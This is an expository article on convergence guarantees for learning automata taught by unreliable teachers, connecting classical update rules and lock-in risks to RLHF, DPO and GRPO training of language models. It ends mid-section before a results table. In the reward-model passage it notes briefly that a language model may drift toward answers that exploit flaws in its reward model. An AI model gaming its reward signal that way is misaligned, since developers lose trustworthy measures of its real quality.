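# Convergence guarantees for learning from an unreliable or changing teacher

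## How a learner depends on its teacher, and what convergence means

A learning automaton is a simple mathematical learner that picks one of a few actions at random, gets a reward or a penalty, and adjusts its choice probabilities accordingly. Psychologists and engineers have studied such learners since the 1950s, and much of their work concerns where the learner ends up when the feedback is unreliable. The same question now arises for language models, which developers train on human ratings and automatic grading. *Learning Automata* (Narendra and Thathachar, 1974), the survey that gave these learners their name, explains the idea with a student and a teacher.

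The student picks one of a fixed set of answers to a question, and the teacher replies "right" or "wrong". The teacher makes errors, so either reply can follow any answer, including the correct one. The task is still possible because the reply "wrong" is least likely after the correct answer. Suppose there are two answers, and the teacher says "wrong" to the correct one 20% of the time and to the false one 40% of the time. If the student tries each answer once, the replies favour the correct answer 32% of the time, favour the false one 12% of the time, and are the same for both 56% of the time. So the student has to keep asking, and needs a rule for choosing an answer based on a long series of replies.

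In the theory, the student is the automaton, the alternative answers are its actions, and the teacher is whatever gives the feedback. (Most of the literature calls the teacher the "environment", because in engineering the feedback may come from a bioreactor or a telephone network.) The automaton holds one probability for each action, p₁, p₂ and so on, and these add up to one. They start out equal because it has no information yet about which action is better. At each trial it draws an action, receives a reward or a penalty, and changes the probabilities before the next draw. The chance that the teacher penalises a given action is that action's penalty probability, c₁, c₂ and so on, and the best action is the one with the lowest penalty probability. The automaton doesn't know the penalty probabilities in advance. A teacher is stationary if its penalty probabilities never change and nonstationary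 if they vary over time.

Feedback can also be graded. Narendra and Thathachar allow a finite set of values, or any value between 0 and 1, instead of just yes or no. Ünsal notes in the thesis chapter *Stochastic Learning Automata* that the main results also hold for graded feedback, with an action's average penalty score replacing its penalty probability.

A convergence guarantee is a theorem about where the learner ends up, given certain assumptions about the teacher. Its value depends on how good that end point is and how strong the assumptions are.

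### Four norms of behaviour

Narendra and Thathachar judge a learner by its average penalty, the chance that its next action draws a penalty given its current probabilities. At trial n, with r actions, this is

M(n) = p₁(n)c₁ + p₂(n)c₂ + … + p_r(n)c_r

A learner that chooses at random and never improves has an average penalty of M₀ = (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_r)/r. For the teacher above, with c = (0.2, 0.4), this average is 0.3. Always choosing the first action gives the lowest possible average, 0.2, so learning can lower the average penalty by at most 0.1.

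The survey defines four norms relative to this benchmark. E is the average over many runs, lim is the value a quantity approaches as the trials continue, and c_min is the lowest penalty probability.

- Expedient: lim E[M(n)] < M₀. In the long run the learner draws fewer penalties on average than one that chooses at random.
- Optimal: lim E[M(n)] = c_min. In the long run the learner chooses the best action with probability one.
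- ε-optimal: lim E[M(n)] < c_min + ε, for any ε above zero, given a suitable choice of the rule's parameters. A small enough step size brings the learner as close as one likes to the lowest possible penalty.
- Absolutely expedient: E[M(n+1) | p(n)] < M(n), for every n, for all probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, and for all possible values of c. The expected penalty falls at every step, whatever the teacher's fixed penalty probabilities are.

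Expediency is a weak guarantee. If p is the long-run probability of choosing the better action, the average penalty with c = (0.2, 0.4) is 0.4 − 0.2p, and a learner is expedient if this is below 0.3. A learner that ends up choosing the better action 51% of the time qualifies, with an average penalty of 0.298. ε-optimality is much stricter; with ε = 0.01, the long-run average penalty must be below 0.21, so the learner must choose the better action more than 95% of the time. Absolute expediency restricts the learner's behavior during learning as well as its long-run result, and Narendra and Thathachar report that it implies ε-optimality against every stationary teacher. Ünsal writes that nobody had found a general algorithm that ensures full optimality.

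When the teacher is nonstationary, the standard for judging a learner changes over time. Ünsal calls a learner expedient in this case if, from some trial onward, its expected penalty stays below that of random choice at the same moment. If no single action stays best throughout, an optimal learner minimises the penalty averaged over all trials.

The E in these formulas denotes an average over runs, and very different outcomes can give the same average. A long-run figure of 0.21 could mean that in every run the learner ends up choosing the better action 95% of the time. It could also mean that the learner ends up always choosing the better action in 95% of runs and always choosing the worse one in the other 5%. The difference may matter a good deal to someone who trains a single system, because they get only one run.

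Under some learning rules, each run ends in an absorbing state, one the learner can no longer leave, such as always choosing the same action. Narendra and Thathachar stress that the chance of settling on the right action depends on the starting probabilities. Under other rules, the action probabilities keep fluctuating in every run, and only their distribution across many runs converges, to the same shape wherever the learner started.

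The expected probability of the best action can rise at every step without tending to one, since it may level off at, say, 0.95. Some early researchers argued that it must tend to one because it keeps rising and cannot exceed one. Narendra and Thathachar list this among several fallacious arguments in the field, and they downgrade a number of rules from optimal to ε-optimal as a result. Some definitions remained loose after their work. *On epsilon-optimality of the pursuit learning algorithm* (2011) describes ε-optimality as the field's gold standard, then points out that the literature contains two notions of it, one weaker than the other.

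### Two update rules

The norms describe the results of the update rule, the formula by which one piece of feedback changes the probabilities. Two linear rules dominate the theory.

The reward-inaction rule (L_R-I) moves the learner toward an action that earns a reward and does nothing after a penalty. With two actions and a step size a between 0 and 1, a reward for action 1 gives

p₁ → p₁ + a(1 − p₁)  
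p₂ → (1 − a)p₂

After a penalty both probabilities stay as they were. For action 2 the formulas are the same with the subscripts exchanged.

The reward-penalty rule (L_R-P) treats rewards in the same way, but a penalty for action 1 gives

p₁ → (1 − a)p₁  
p₂ → p₂ + a(1 − p₂)

Suppose a learner with p₁ = p₂ = 0.5 and a = 0.1 chooses action 1. If the teacher rewards the choice, both rules raise p₁ to 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.55 and lower p₂ to 0.45. If the teacher penalises it, the reward-inaction rule leaves both probabilities at 0.5, while the reward-penalty rule lowers p₁ to 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 and raises p₂ to 0.55.

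With c = (0.2, 0.4), the expected value of p₁ after that one step rises from 0.5 to 0.505 under reward-inaction and to 0.51 under reward-penalty, so the learner that also uses penalties moves twice as fast at the start. When p₁ = 0.9, the reward-inaction learner still improves on average, to 0.9018, but the reward-penalty learner falls to 0.886. It chooses action 1 so often that most of its penalties come from that action, even though it is the better one, and each penalty for action 1 lowers p₁. Its expected average penalty rises from 0.22 to about 0.223, so the reward-penalty rule is not absolutely expedient.

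In the long run, the reward-inaction learner settles on a single action, usually the best one, while the reward-penalty learner keeps trying both. One compromise is to have the learner take a much smaller step after a penalty than after a reward, which keeps it from ever settling on one action. Lakshmivarahan and Thathachar worked out in 1973 which rules are absolutely expedient. As Armstrong (2026) summarises their result in *Hierarchical Learning Automata Without a Shared Reinforcement Signal*, the probabilities of the actions the learner did not choose must change in proportion to their current values, by a factor that does not depend on which action it chose.

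A larger step size speeds up convergence but raises the chance of settling on the wrong action. This is why the definition of ε-optimality requires "a small enough step size", and why the learner needs more feedback when the guarantee is closer to the optimum. In *Improving the Speed of Response of Learning Algorithms Using Multiple Models*, Narendra, Mukhopadhyay and Wang (2015) simulated reward-inaction with a = 0.015, and typical runs converged after about 500 steps with two actions and about 2,000 with ten.

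### Origins

The rules began as descriptions of how animals and people learn. Bush and Mosteller (1953), in *A Stochastic Model with Applications to Learning*, represented each event in an experiment as a linear change in the probabilities of two alternatives, and applied the model to rats in a T-shaped maze, dogs in avoidance training and human subjects in a two-choice task. Butler (1961), in *Psychology and Mathematics*, described a striking finding of this school for a general audience. Experimenters reinforced one response 75% of the time and the other 25%. People came to choose the first response about 75% of the time, as the theory had predicted, although they would have earned more rewards by always choosing it.

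If each response earns a reward at those rates, such a subject is penalized on 37.5% of trials, compared with 50% for choosing at random and 25% for always choosing the first response. By the later definitions, the subject is only expedient. A psychologist could count that as a success for the model, but it falls short for an engineer who wants a machine to find the best action, and the stricter norms come from engineering.

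In the Soviet Union, Tsetlin's *Certain problems in the behavior of finite automata* (1961) began the study of learners with a finite number of internal states, which move between states according to the feedback. Varshavskii and Vorontsova's *On the behavior of stochastic automata with a variable structure* (1963) let the probabilities of these moves change, so that the learner could use fewer states. Shapiro and Narendra later arrived at the reward-inaction rule independently of the psychologists and brought it into engineering. The rule is still in use. Armstrong gives the example of a platform that sends each user request to one of several providers of AI models, scores the outcome, and shifts its traffic among them.

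### How language models learn from feedback

A language model gives each possible answer y to a prompt x some probability, π(y | x), and training on feedback changes these probabilities. Before this training, the model has already learned to predict text from a very large collection of writing, and usually also to imitate worked examples of good answers. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers also train on feedback because good examples are expensive and people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

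Such a comparison produces a preference label, a judgment that one of two answers is better. In an example Liu and colleagues take from a public dataset, the question is who the president of South Africa is. One model's answer was Jacob Zuma. Another model's answer was Cyril Ramaphosa, with advice to check a recent source, and the label marks this second answer as better.

To turn labels into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every answer a hidden score r and makes the chance of a preference depend only on the gap between two scores:

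P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B)

where σ is shorthand for the function in the middle. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of one gives 73%, and a gap of three gives 95%. The model thus has a fallible teacher built into it, though of a particular kind, one whose slips are common when two answers are nearly as good as each other and rare when they are far apart. Because only gaps count, adding ten to every score would change nothing.

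A reward model is a second network that learns these scores. Developers typically take a language model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and train it to maximize the probability of the observed labels. In the next stage, the language model being trained writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The objective is the expected score minus a penalty, weighted by τ, for moving away from a reference model, usually the language model as it was before this stage. Without the penalty, the language model may drift toward answers that exploit flaws in the reward model. During this stage the reward model is the teacher, and the raters affect the outcome only through it.

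Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the reward model. Rafailov and colleagues, who introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), started from the fact that the objective just described has an exact solution:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/τ) / Z(x)

Here π_ref is the reference model and Z(x) is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the score gives r = τ log(π*/π_ref) + τ log Z(x). The last term is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts one score from the other. What remains can go straight into the Bradley-Terry formula, and training minimises

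−log σ( β [ log π(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x) − log π(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x) ] )

where y_w is the preferred answer, y_l the rejected one, and β is another name for τ. Before training, π equals π_ref, the bracket is zero and the implied chance of the observed preference is 50%. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the bracket becomes log 4. With β = 1 the implied chance is then 80%, and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.22.

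In DPO, the teacher finishes giving feedback before the learner starts training. *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (2026) contrasts this with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model keeps writing new answers during training and gets feedback on them. For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers, a grader scores them, and each answer's advantage is its score minus the group average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one of four answers to a mathematics problem is correct and the grader gives scores of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the correct answer gets an advantage of about 1.73 and the others about −0.58 each. Training then makes the correct answer more likely and the others less likely. If all four pass or all four fail, every advantage is zero and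 the scores don't change the model. GRPO is one of the policy-gradient algorithms, which have a formal link to the reward-inaction rule.

The grader in GRPO is often a program. *Teaching Language Models to Think in Code* (2026) uses exact matching against a known answer, so it needs no learned reward model. The grader can also be another language model. In one set-up in *Rethinking Reward Supervision* (2026), a fixed judge model scores each answer from 1 to 10 by comparing it with a reference. *FLOORA* (2026), which concerns a model for architectural design, adds the score of a reward model to the results of automatic checks.

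Developers combine these methods, so one model may learn from several kinds of teacher in turn. The reasoning version of the open model Olmo 3 first imitated about 2.3 million worked solutions, then trained with DPO on about 200,000 pairs of answers, and then trained with reinforcement learning (*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, 2026). The developers of Apertus 1.5, another open model, put reinforcement learning before DPO (*Represented but misread*, 2026).

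The two settings correspond fairly well, but they differ in ways that matter for any theorem. An automaton has a few actions, and a reward for one changes the probabilities of the others by a known amount. A language model has more possible answers than anyone could list, and it gets a different prompt at each trial. All its probabilities depend on a single set of weights, so feedback on one answer can change its answers to other questions in ways that no simple formula gives. Preference labels also indicate only which of two answers is better, and both may be bad.

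| Learning automaton | Language model trained on feedback |
|---|---|
| Action | Answer to a prompt |
| Choice probabilities | The model's probabilities for possible answers, given the prompt |
| Teacher | Rater, reward model or automatic grader |
| Reward | High score, passed check, or preference over the other answer |
| Penalty | Low score, failed check, or rejection in favour of the other answer |
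| Penalty probability | Chance that the rater or grader rejects a given answer |
| Step size | Learning rate, which sets how far one round of feedback moves the weights |

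## A teacher who errs at a fixed rate

The simplest faulty teacher makes errors at random, at fixed rates that the learner cannot affect. Each error is independent of the others. Most of the classical theorems concern this stationary teacher. Where the learner ends up depends on both the teacher and the learner's update rule. The teacher from the last section, with c = (0.2, 0.4), can serve as an example.

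A trial with two actions has four possible outcomes. The table gives the probability of each and the resulting change in p₁, the probability of choosing the better action.

| Event | Probability | Change in p₁, reward-penalty | Change in p₁, reward-inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1, reward | p₁(1 − c₁) | +a·p₂ | +a·p₂ |
| Action 1, penalty | p₁c₁ | −a·p₁ | 0 |
| Action 2, reward | p₂(1 − c₂) | −a·p₁ | −a·p₁ |
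| Action 2, penalty | p₂c₂ | +a·p₂ | 0 |

Multiplying each change by its probability and adding up gives the expected step of each rule.

### The reward-penalty rule settles on a mixture

For the reward-penalty rule, most terms cancel and the expected step is

a(p₂c₂ − p₁c₁)

Here p₁c₁ is the share of trials on which action 1 draws a penalty, and p₂c₂ is the same for action 2. On average the learner moves away from whichever action draws more penalties, until the two draw equally many. This happens at p₁ = c₂/(c₁ + c₂), which for c = (0.2, 0.4) is 2/3. The average penalty is then 2/3 × 0.2 + 1/3 × 0.4 = 0.267. This is lower than the 0.3 from choosing at random, so the rule is expedient, but it is well above the 0.2 from always choosing the better action.

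With a smaller step size, the mean of p₁ still approaches 2/3, only more slowly. Its distance from 2/3 is multiplied by 1 − a(c₁ + c₂) on each trial, so this distance shrinks by 6% per trial when a = 0.1. A smaller step size also reduces the long-run variation of p₁ around 2/3, from a standard deviation of about 0.14 when a = 0.1 to about 0.04 when a = 0.01. In the long run, a learner with a very small step size therefore still chooses the worse action on almost exactly one trial in three.

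The same formula reproduces the psychologists' finding from the 1950s. If the teacher penalises one response 25% of the time and the other 75%, the mean probability of choosing the better response settles at 0.75/(0.25 + 0.75), or 75%. People also came to choose the better response 75% of the time.

With more actions the result gets worse. *Multiaction Learning Automata Possessing Ergodicity of the Mean* (Oommen and Thathachar, 1985) shows that the long-run probability of each action is inversely proportional to its penalty probability cᵢ, and that the average penalty is the harmonic mean of the penalty probabilities. The harmonic mean never exceeds the ordinary mean, so the rule is expedient against every stationary teacher. In one of the paper's examples, five actions have penalty probabilities of 0.65, 0.2, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.85. In the long run, the rule chooses the best action only 41% of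 the time, and the average penalty is 0.41, compared with 0.52 for random choice and 0.2 for always choosing the best action.

### The reward-inaction rule drifts the right way

For the reward-inaction rule the expected step is

a·p₁p₂(c₂ − c₁)

This is positive whenever action 1 is better and the learner could still choose either action. The average penalty falls in expectation at every trial, by a·p₁p₂(c₂ − c₁)², so the rule is absolutely expedient. Ignoring penalties therefore makes the rule keep improving on average instead of stalling at 2/3.

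In a single run, p₁ goes to either 0 or 1, and the learner can settle on the worse action. The expected step contains the product p₁p₂, so it vanishes at both values. A learner that almost never chooses action 1 is almost never rewarded for it, so it has almost no way to recover.

Early papers missed this when they took the steady rise in the expected value of p₁ as proof of success, the fallacy mentioned in the last section. Narendra and Thathachar trace the argument to papers each had written with other colleagues, including the one in which Shapiro and Narendra presented the reward-inaction rule as optimal. Since every run ends at 0 or 1, the average converges to the share of runs that end at 1. Lamberton, Pagès and Tarrès (2004), in *When can the two-armed bandit algorithm be trusted?*, write this share as the starting value of p₁ plus the sum of the expected steps. Those steps shrink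 to zero as runs settle at either 0 or 1, so the sum can be too small to bring the share to 1.

A second mistake was to treat the expected step as the actual step. On that view, p₁ = 0 is unstable because the expected step pushes the learner away from it, so a learner should never end there. Narendra and Thathachar found no justification for this reasoning, which they attribute to Varshavskii and Vorontsova and to Chandrasekaran and Shen's *On Expediency and Convergence in Variable-Structure Automata* (1968). Random processes usually escape from an unstable point because noise moves them off it, but Lamberton and colleagues explain that near p₁ = 0 the noise disappears along with the drift. They call such a point a "noiseless trap".

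The 1974 survey also corrected an interpretation of the reward-penalty rule. The long-run values that Chandrasekaran and Shen had given for its probabilities were averages, and no single run settles at 2/3.

### How often the learner locks in on the worse action

A large step size makes the danger easy to see. Let a = 0.5 and let the learner start at p₁ = p₂ = 0.5. Under reward-inaction only rewarded trials change anything, and each reward for action 2 halves p₁. The chance that the next reward goes to action 2 is

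p₂(0.6) / [p₂(0.6) + p₁(0.8)]

since the teacher rewards action 2 on 60% of its trials and action 1 on 80%. At the start this is 0.3/0.7, or 43%. If action 2 wins, p₁ falls to 0.25 and the chance that action 2 also gets the next reward rises to 69%. After that it is 84%, 92%, 96%, and so on. The factors approach one so quickly that their infinite product is about 0.21. In about a fifth of all runs, then, the worse action wins every reward from the first trial onward, and the learner never gets a single reward for the better one.

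The true chance of locking in the worse action is higher, because this can also happen after the better action has earned a few rewards. With a = 0.1, each reward for action 2 lowers p₁ by only a tenth, so locking in the worse action through an unbroken run of rewards takes a much longer run, and the product falls to about 0.0006. The product is then a very poor estimate of the true chance, because a learner with small steps rarely locks in the worse action through one unbroken run but can drift to it through a long series of gains and losses.

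*On the Linear Model with Two Absorbing Barriers* (Norman, 1968) gives bounds that also cover these runs. Psychologists had used the rule to describe animals choosing between two responses when a missed reward seemed to have no effect. Norman set out to give the first proof that, with a small step size, such a learner seldom settles on the less favourable response.

Let γ(p) be the chance of ending on the worse action when the learner now chooses it with probability p. One more trial cannot change this chance on average, so γ(p) must equal the expected value of γ one trial later. That equation, together with γ(0) = 0 and γ(1) = 1, determines γ, but the solution rarely has a simple form. Norman therefore used functions that satisfy an inequality to bound γ. Suppose that ψ(0) = 0, ψ(1) = 1, and ψ(p) is never smaller than the expected value of ψ one trial later. Applying this inequality trial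 after trial shows that ψ(p) is at least the expected value of ψ at the end of the run. By then the learner's probability of choosing the worse action has reached 0 or 1, so this expected value is the chance of ending at 1, which is γ(p). So ψ is an upper bound on γ, and reversing the inequality gives a lower bound.

Exponential functions do the job. Both bounds have the form

(e^(xp/a) − 1) / (e^(x/a) − 1)

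with a different constant x in each. The constants depend on the ratio of the two reward rates, here 0.8/0.6, and come to about 0.55 for the upper bound and 0.61 for the lower. From an even start the formula simplifies to 1/(1 + e^(x/2a)). Because a stands in the denominator of an exponent, a modest cut in the step size has a very large effect.

The next table compares this with speed. Its second column gives the number of trials p₁ would take to rise from 0.5 to 0.95 if every step equalled its expected value.

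| Step size a | Trials to reach p₁ = 0.95 | Chance of ending on the worse action |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 30 | 35% to 37% |
| 0.1 | about 150 | 4.6% to 6.0% |
| 0.05 | about 300 | 0.23% to 0.41% |
| 0.01 | about 1,500 | about one in a trillion at most |

With this teacher, the learner needs only ten times as many trials to cut its failure rate from one in twenty to a level too low to ever observe. This is a numerical example of ε-optimality, although the risk of failure stays above zero for any fixed step size.

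Norman proved that γ depends on the teacher's reward rates only through their ratio. A teacher who rewards the two actions 8% and 6% of the time therefore creates the same lock-in risk as one who rewards them 80% and 60% of the time, although learning takes ten times as long. A more lenient teacher is harder to learn from. With c = (0.02, 0.04), the worse action still draws twice as many penalties as the better one, but the reward rates of 98% and 96% are nearly equal. At a = 0.1, the learner then ends on the worse action about 45% of the time. This mistake adds only two penalties per hundred trials, so it matters little unless those penalties stand for serious failures.

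The starting point also matters. If the learner begins with a 10% chance of choosing the better action, with the original teacher and a = 0.1, its chance of ending on the worse action is between 54% and 58% by Norman's bounds, even though the same step size is safe from an even start.

Differences between learners also raise the overall failure rate. If half of a group starts with a 30% chance of choosing the worse action and half with a 70% chance, between 8.6% and 10.3% of the group settle on that action, even though the average starting chance is still 50%. Norman suggested this as a possible reason why, in one experiment where the simulated rats all started at exactly 50%, a few more real rats than simulated ones settled on the unfavourable side.

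### What absolute expediency requires

Reward-inaction is one of a whole family of rules whose expected penalty always falls. Narendra and Thathachar's survey gives the exact form of Lakshmivarahan and Thathachar's theorem about this family, which the last section summarised. Consider any rule that, after a reward, lowers the probability of each action j that the learner did not choose by an amount fⱼ(p), and after a penalty raises it by gⱼ(p). The chosen action gets whatever makes the probabilities add up to one. Such a rule is absolutely expedient if and only if

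f₁/p₁ = f₂/p₂ = … = f_r/p_r = λ(p)

g₁/p₁ = g₂/p₂ = … = g_r/p_r = μ(p)

where λ lies between 0 and 1, and μ is at least 0 and small enough to keep every probability between 0 and 1. So the unchosen actions all shrink or grow by the same percentage. Reward-inaction satisfies this with λ = a and μ = 0.

Working out the expected step shows why the condition is sufficient. For any such rule the expected change in pᵢ is

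(λ + μ)·pᵢ·(M − cᵢ)

where M is the current average penalty. An action gains ground exactly when its penalty probability is below the current average. (GRPO, the method that reinforces a language model's above-average answers, has a drift of the same kind.) It follows that M itself falls by λ + μ times the variance of the penalty probabilities across the learner's choices. A variance is positive unless the learner has settled on one action or all its remaining actions are equally good, so improvement is certain on average, whatever the values of c.

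That last clause excludes some plausible rules. In a version of Varshavskii and Vorontsova's nonlinear rule, every reward or penalty moves p₁ up or down by the same amount, a·p₁p₂. Narendra and Thathachar report that this rule is ε-optimal only if one penalty probability is below one half and the other is above. With penalty probabilities c = (0.2, 0.4), both are below one half, and the expected change in p₁ is a·p₁p₂(0.6p₁ − 0.2p₂), which is negative when p₁ is under 0.25. A learner that starts there drifts toward the worse action, because it chooses that action so often that the resulting rewards outweigh the better action's higher reward rate.

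The reward-penalty rule fails the condition in a different way. Suppose p₁ = 0.01 and a = 0.1. A penalty for action 2 raises p₁ to 0.109, almost eleven times its old value. Such jumps make the rule overshoot when action 1 is worse, but they also help the learner recover when action 1 is better. Under an absolutely expedient rule, a trial of action 2 changes p₁ only in proportion to its current value. A small p₁ can therefore jump only if the learner chooses action 1 and gets a reward, and when p₁ is zero the learner never chooses action 1. Lakshmivarahan (1981), in *Absolutely Expedient Algorithms*, shows that the absorbing states of these rules are exactly those in which the learner always chooses the same action.

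The guarantee of steady improvement and the risk of locking in the wrong choice therefore have the same source. Oommen and Thathachar proved a related result, that no rule is absolutely expedient if its average probabilities follow a simple linear law and eventually stop depending on their starting values, as they do under reward-penalty.

### Removing the trap

One solution is to shrink the step size as learning proceeds. Lamberton and colleagues proved that reward-inaction with step size 1/(n + 1) at trial n converges to the better action with probability one, whatever the reward rates.

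The reason is how fast the chance of trying a neglected action falls. Suppose action 2 wins a reward at every trial. With a fixed step of 0.5, the chance of trying action 1 runs 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. These chances have a finite sum, so the learner may never try action 1 again. With the shrinking step, they run 1/2, 1/4, 1/6, 1/8 and so on, which add up to infinity, so the learner is certain to try action 1 again eventually. With step sizes that shrink more slowly, such as 1/√n, the learner may still never return to action 1.

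The learner with step size 1/(n + 1) gains certainty but learns much more slowly. If every step equalled its expected value, it would need nearly four million trials to bring p₁ from 0.5 to 0.95, against about 1,500 for a fixed step of 0.01. Few people would accept that many extra trials to avoid a risk of one in a trillion. The result is more useful when the reward rates are unknown, because then nobody can tell which fixed step is small enough.

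In *A penalized bandit algorithm*, Lamberton and Pagès proposed a faster method that uses penalties again. The learner moves by *a* after a reward and by only ρ·*a* after a penalty, and ρ shrinks toward zero over time. When p₁ is near 0, the learner almost always chooses the worse action, and each penalty raises p₁ by an amount that doesn't depend on how small p₁ is, so the learner no longer gets trapped there. When p₁ is near 1, penalties keep it from quite reaching 1. For c = (0.2, 0.4), the learner still chooses the worse action with probability roughly ρ, which goes to zero as ρ does.

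Gadat, Panloup and Saadane (2015), in *Regret bounds for Narendra-Shapiro bandit algorithms*, measured how much this reduces regret, the reward a learner loses compared with always choosing the best action. If a rule can lock in on the wrong action, its regret grows in proportion to the number of trials. With a = 0.1 and the teacher above, about one run in twenty loses 0.2 rewards per trial forever, an average across all runs of about 10,000 lost rewards per million trials.

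The regret of the rule with fading penalties grows only with the square root of the number of trials, n, if both a and ρ shrink like 1/√n. The bound weakens when the worse action is rewarded almost every time, because the learner then receives too few penalties to move away from it. Gadat and colleagues fixed this by sometimes applying the small penalty after a reward too. They proved that one such variant has regret of at most 31.1√(2n) for any pair of reward rates, or about 44,000 in a million trials. Their numerical results suggest that the real worst case is nearer 0.9√n, or 900. No method can improve on the square root in general, so this small correction brings the old rule within a constant factor of the best possible regret.

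### Learning from the whole record

The rules so far use each reply once and then discard it. Pursuit algorithms, which date from the 1980s, keep a record of how often each action has earned a reward. At every trial they move the choice probabilities a fixed fraction of the way toward the action with the best record, whatever the latest reply was. If the record is long, a lucky reward for the worse action does little harm. *On ε-optimality of the pursuit learning algorithm* (Martin and Tilak, 2012) cites simulations in which a method of this type needed about 87% fewer trials than one that uses only the latest reply.

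For years, the proofs that pursuit algorithms are ε-optimal contained a gap. They correctly showed that at any sufficiently late trial, the best action very probably has the best record. They then used a stronger statement that does not follow, that very probably the best action has the best record at every trial from some point onward. If the record were misleading on 1% of trials, independently each time, it would be right at any given trial with probability 99%, but right throughout 1,000 trials with probability of only about 0.00004. The proofs needed the stronger statement because the probability of choosing the best action rises steadily only while that action has the best record. Martin and Tilak found this gap or a similar one in papers published between 1987 and 2004, and noted that newer papers were copying the argument word for word.

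The gap hides a real danger that reward-inaction also faces. If the best action has bad luck early on, the learner pursues another, and with a fixed step the chance of trying the best action shrinks by the same percentage at every trial. With a step of 0.1, a learner that starts with even odds between two actions and pursues the wrong one has about a 0.3% chance of never trying the better one, and so never updating its bad record.

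Martin and Tilak's repair also resembles the one for reward-inaction. They let the step at trial t be 1 − θ^(1/t), with θ between about 0.37 and 1, which shrinks roughly like 1/t. With θ = 0.5, the step is 0.5 at the first trial, 0.067 at the tenth and 0.007 at the hundredth. The learner then keeps trying the best action often enough for its record to become and stay accurate, so the proof holds. In their experiments, more than 95% of runs converged within roughly 25 to 250 trials, orders of magnitude fewer than the theoretical bound. They still consider a small fixed step reasonable in practice, at least for an initial period.

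In *A formal proof of the ε-optimality of absorbing continuous pursuit algorithms*, Zhang, Granmo and colleagues (2014) instead studied a version of the algorithm with absorbing states. They proved that it is ε-optimal using the theory of regular functions, which Norman's bounds also rely on.

### Learning a concept from noisy labels

A teacher's random errors also matter when the learner has to find a classification rule. Rajaraman and Sastry (1997), in *A parallel stochastic algorithm for learning logic expressions under noise*, studied concepts that require each attribute of an object to lie in a certain set. For example, a diagnosis might require that a patient have yellow eyes and a blood value within a certain range.

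A team of automata learns the concept. For an attribute such as eye colour, each colour has an automaton that chooses whether to include that colour. For a numerical attribute, two automata choose the ends of the range. At each trial, the team's choices form a complete concept, which classifies the next example. If the classification agrees with the teacher's label, every automaton gets a reward.

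Suppose the teacher mislabels η% of the examples, with the same error rate for those that fit the concept and those that don't. If a concept would agree with a perfect teacher with probability g, it agrees with this one with probability

(1 − η/50)·g + η/100

As long as η is below 50%, the factor in front of g is positive, so a concept that was better without noise is still better with it. The noise only narrows the gap between scores. With 40% of labels wrong, a perfect concept agrees with the teacher 60% of the time, and one that is right on 80% of examples agrees 56% of the time, so the gap between them shrinks from 20 percentage points to 4.

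The team's guarantee is somewhat weaker than that of a single automaton. With small enough steps, the team reaches a concept that no automaton can improve by changing only its own choice. The correct concept is one of these, and in all the others at least one attribute has an empty set, so no object can fit the concept. The user can easily spot such a failure and start again, though Rajaraman and Sastry never had to in their simulations.

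The theorem's 50% limit understates the harm of noise because the theorem covers only where the team ends up, not how long it takes to get there. Norman's upper bound gives an idea of the slowdown for a single reward-inaction learner choosing between the two concepts above. To keep the same bound on the risk of ending on the worse concept, the learner needs a step about three times smaller at 40% noise than with no noise. The gap that drives the learning is also five times smaller, so the learner needs about sixteen times as many examples.

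## An automatic grader that passes wrong answers and fails right ones

Automatic graders check a language model's final answer against a known solution or run its code on a set of tests. They make two kinds of error. Wrong code may pass all three of its tests, which is a false positive. A grader that compares text may fail the correct answer "0.5" because its key has "1/2", which is a false negative.

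Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how much error of this sort GRPO can tolerate. They assume that the grader errs at random, passing a right answer with probability TPR (the true-positive rate) and a wrong one with probability FPR (the false-positive rate). The difference between the two is Youden's index:

J = TPR − FPR

A perfect grader has J = 1. A grader that passes right and wrong answers equally often has J = 0, and one that passes wrong answers more often than right ones has a negative J.

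The expected step of the reward-inaction rule, a·p₁p₂(c₂ − c₁) from the last section, also depends on J. If action 1 is the right answer and action 2 a wrong one, their penalty probabilities are c₁ = 1 − TPR and c₂ = 1 − FPR, so c₂ − c₁ = J and the expected step is a·p₁p₂·J. The teacher with c = (0.2, 0.4) corresponds to a grader that passes 80% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, with J = 0.2.

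### The GRPO equation

Let p be the probability that the model answers a given prompt incorrectly. The average reward is q = TPR − Jp, and the standard deviation is σ = √(q(1 − q)). GRPO subtracts the average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. In a large group, the mean advantage is Jp/σ for right answers and −J(1 − p)/σ for wrong ones, a gap of J/σ.

The model turns this gap into a change in its log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). The expected change is proportional to the gap times p(1 − p), because a group teaches the most when it contains both right and wrong answers. A small change in the log-odds then changes p by p(1 − p) times as much. Putting the pieces together gives the equation of Rad and colleagues, where η is the learning rate:

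dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²

All the other factors are positive when p is strictly between 0 and 1, so the sign of J determines the direction of change. The share of wrong answers falls toward zero if J > 0, rises toward one if J < 0, and has no tendency to move either way if J = 0.

If the model never gives a right answer, p equals 1 and stays there whatever the grader does. Learning is also slow when p is near 0 or 1. With a perfect grader, the model improves about 4.6 times more slowly on a prompt it gets right 10% of the time than on one it gets right half the time.

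### The experiment on Python code

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction on Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, with 10,239 programming problems for training and 594 for validation. They treated the original test results as correct and randomly flipped them at chosen rates. Each run lasted 1,410 steps (two passes through the training problems), with eight answers per group and no penalty for moving away from the reference model. The table gives the average of five runs per setting. The untrained model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on the first attempt.

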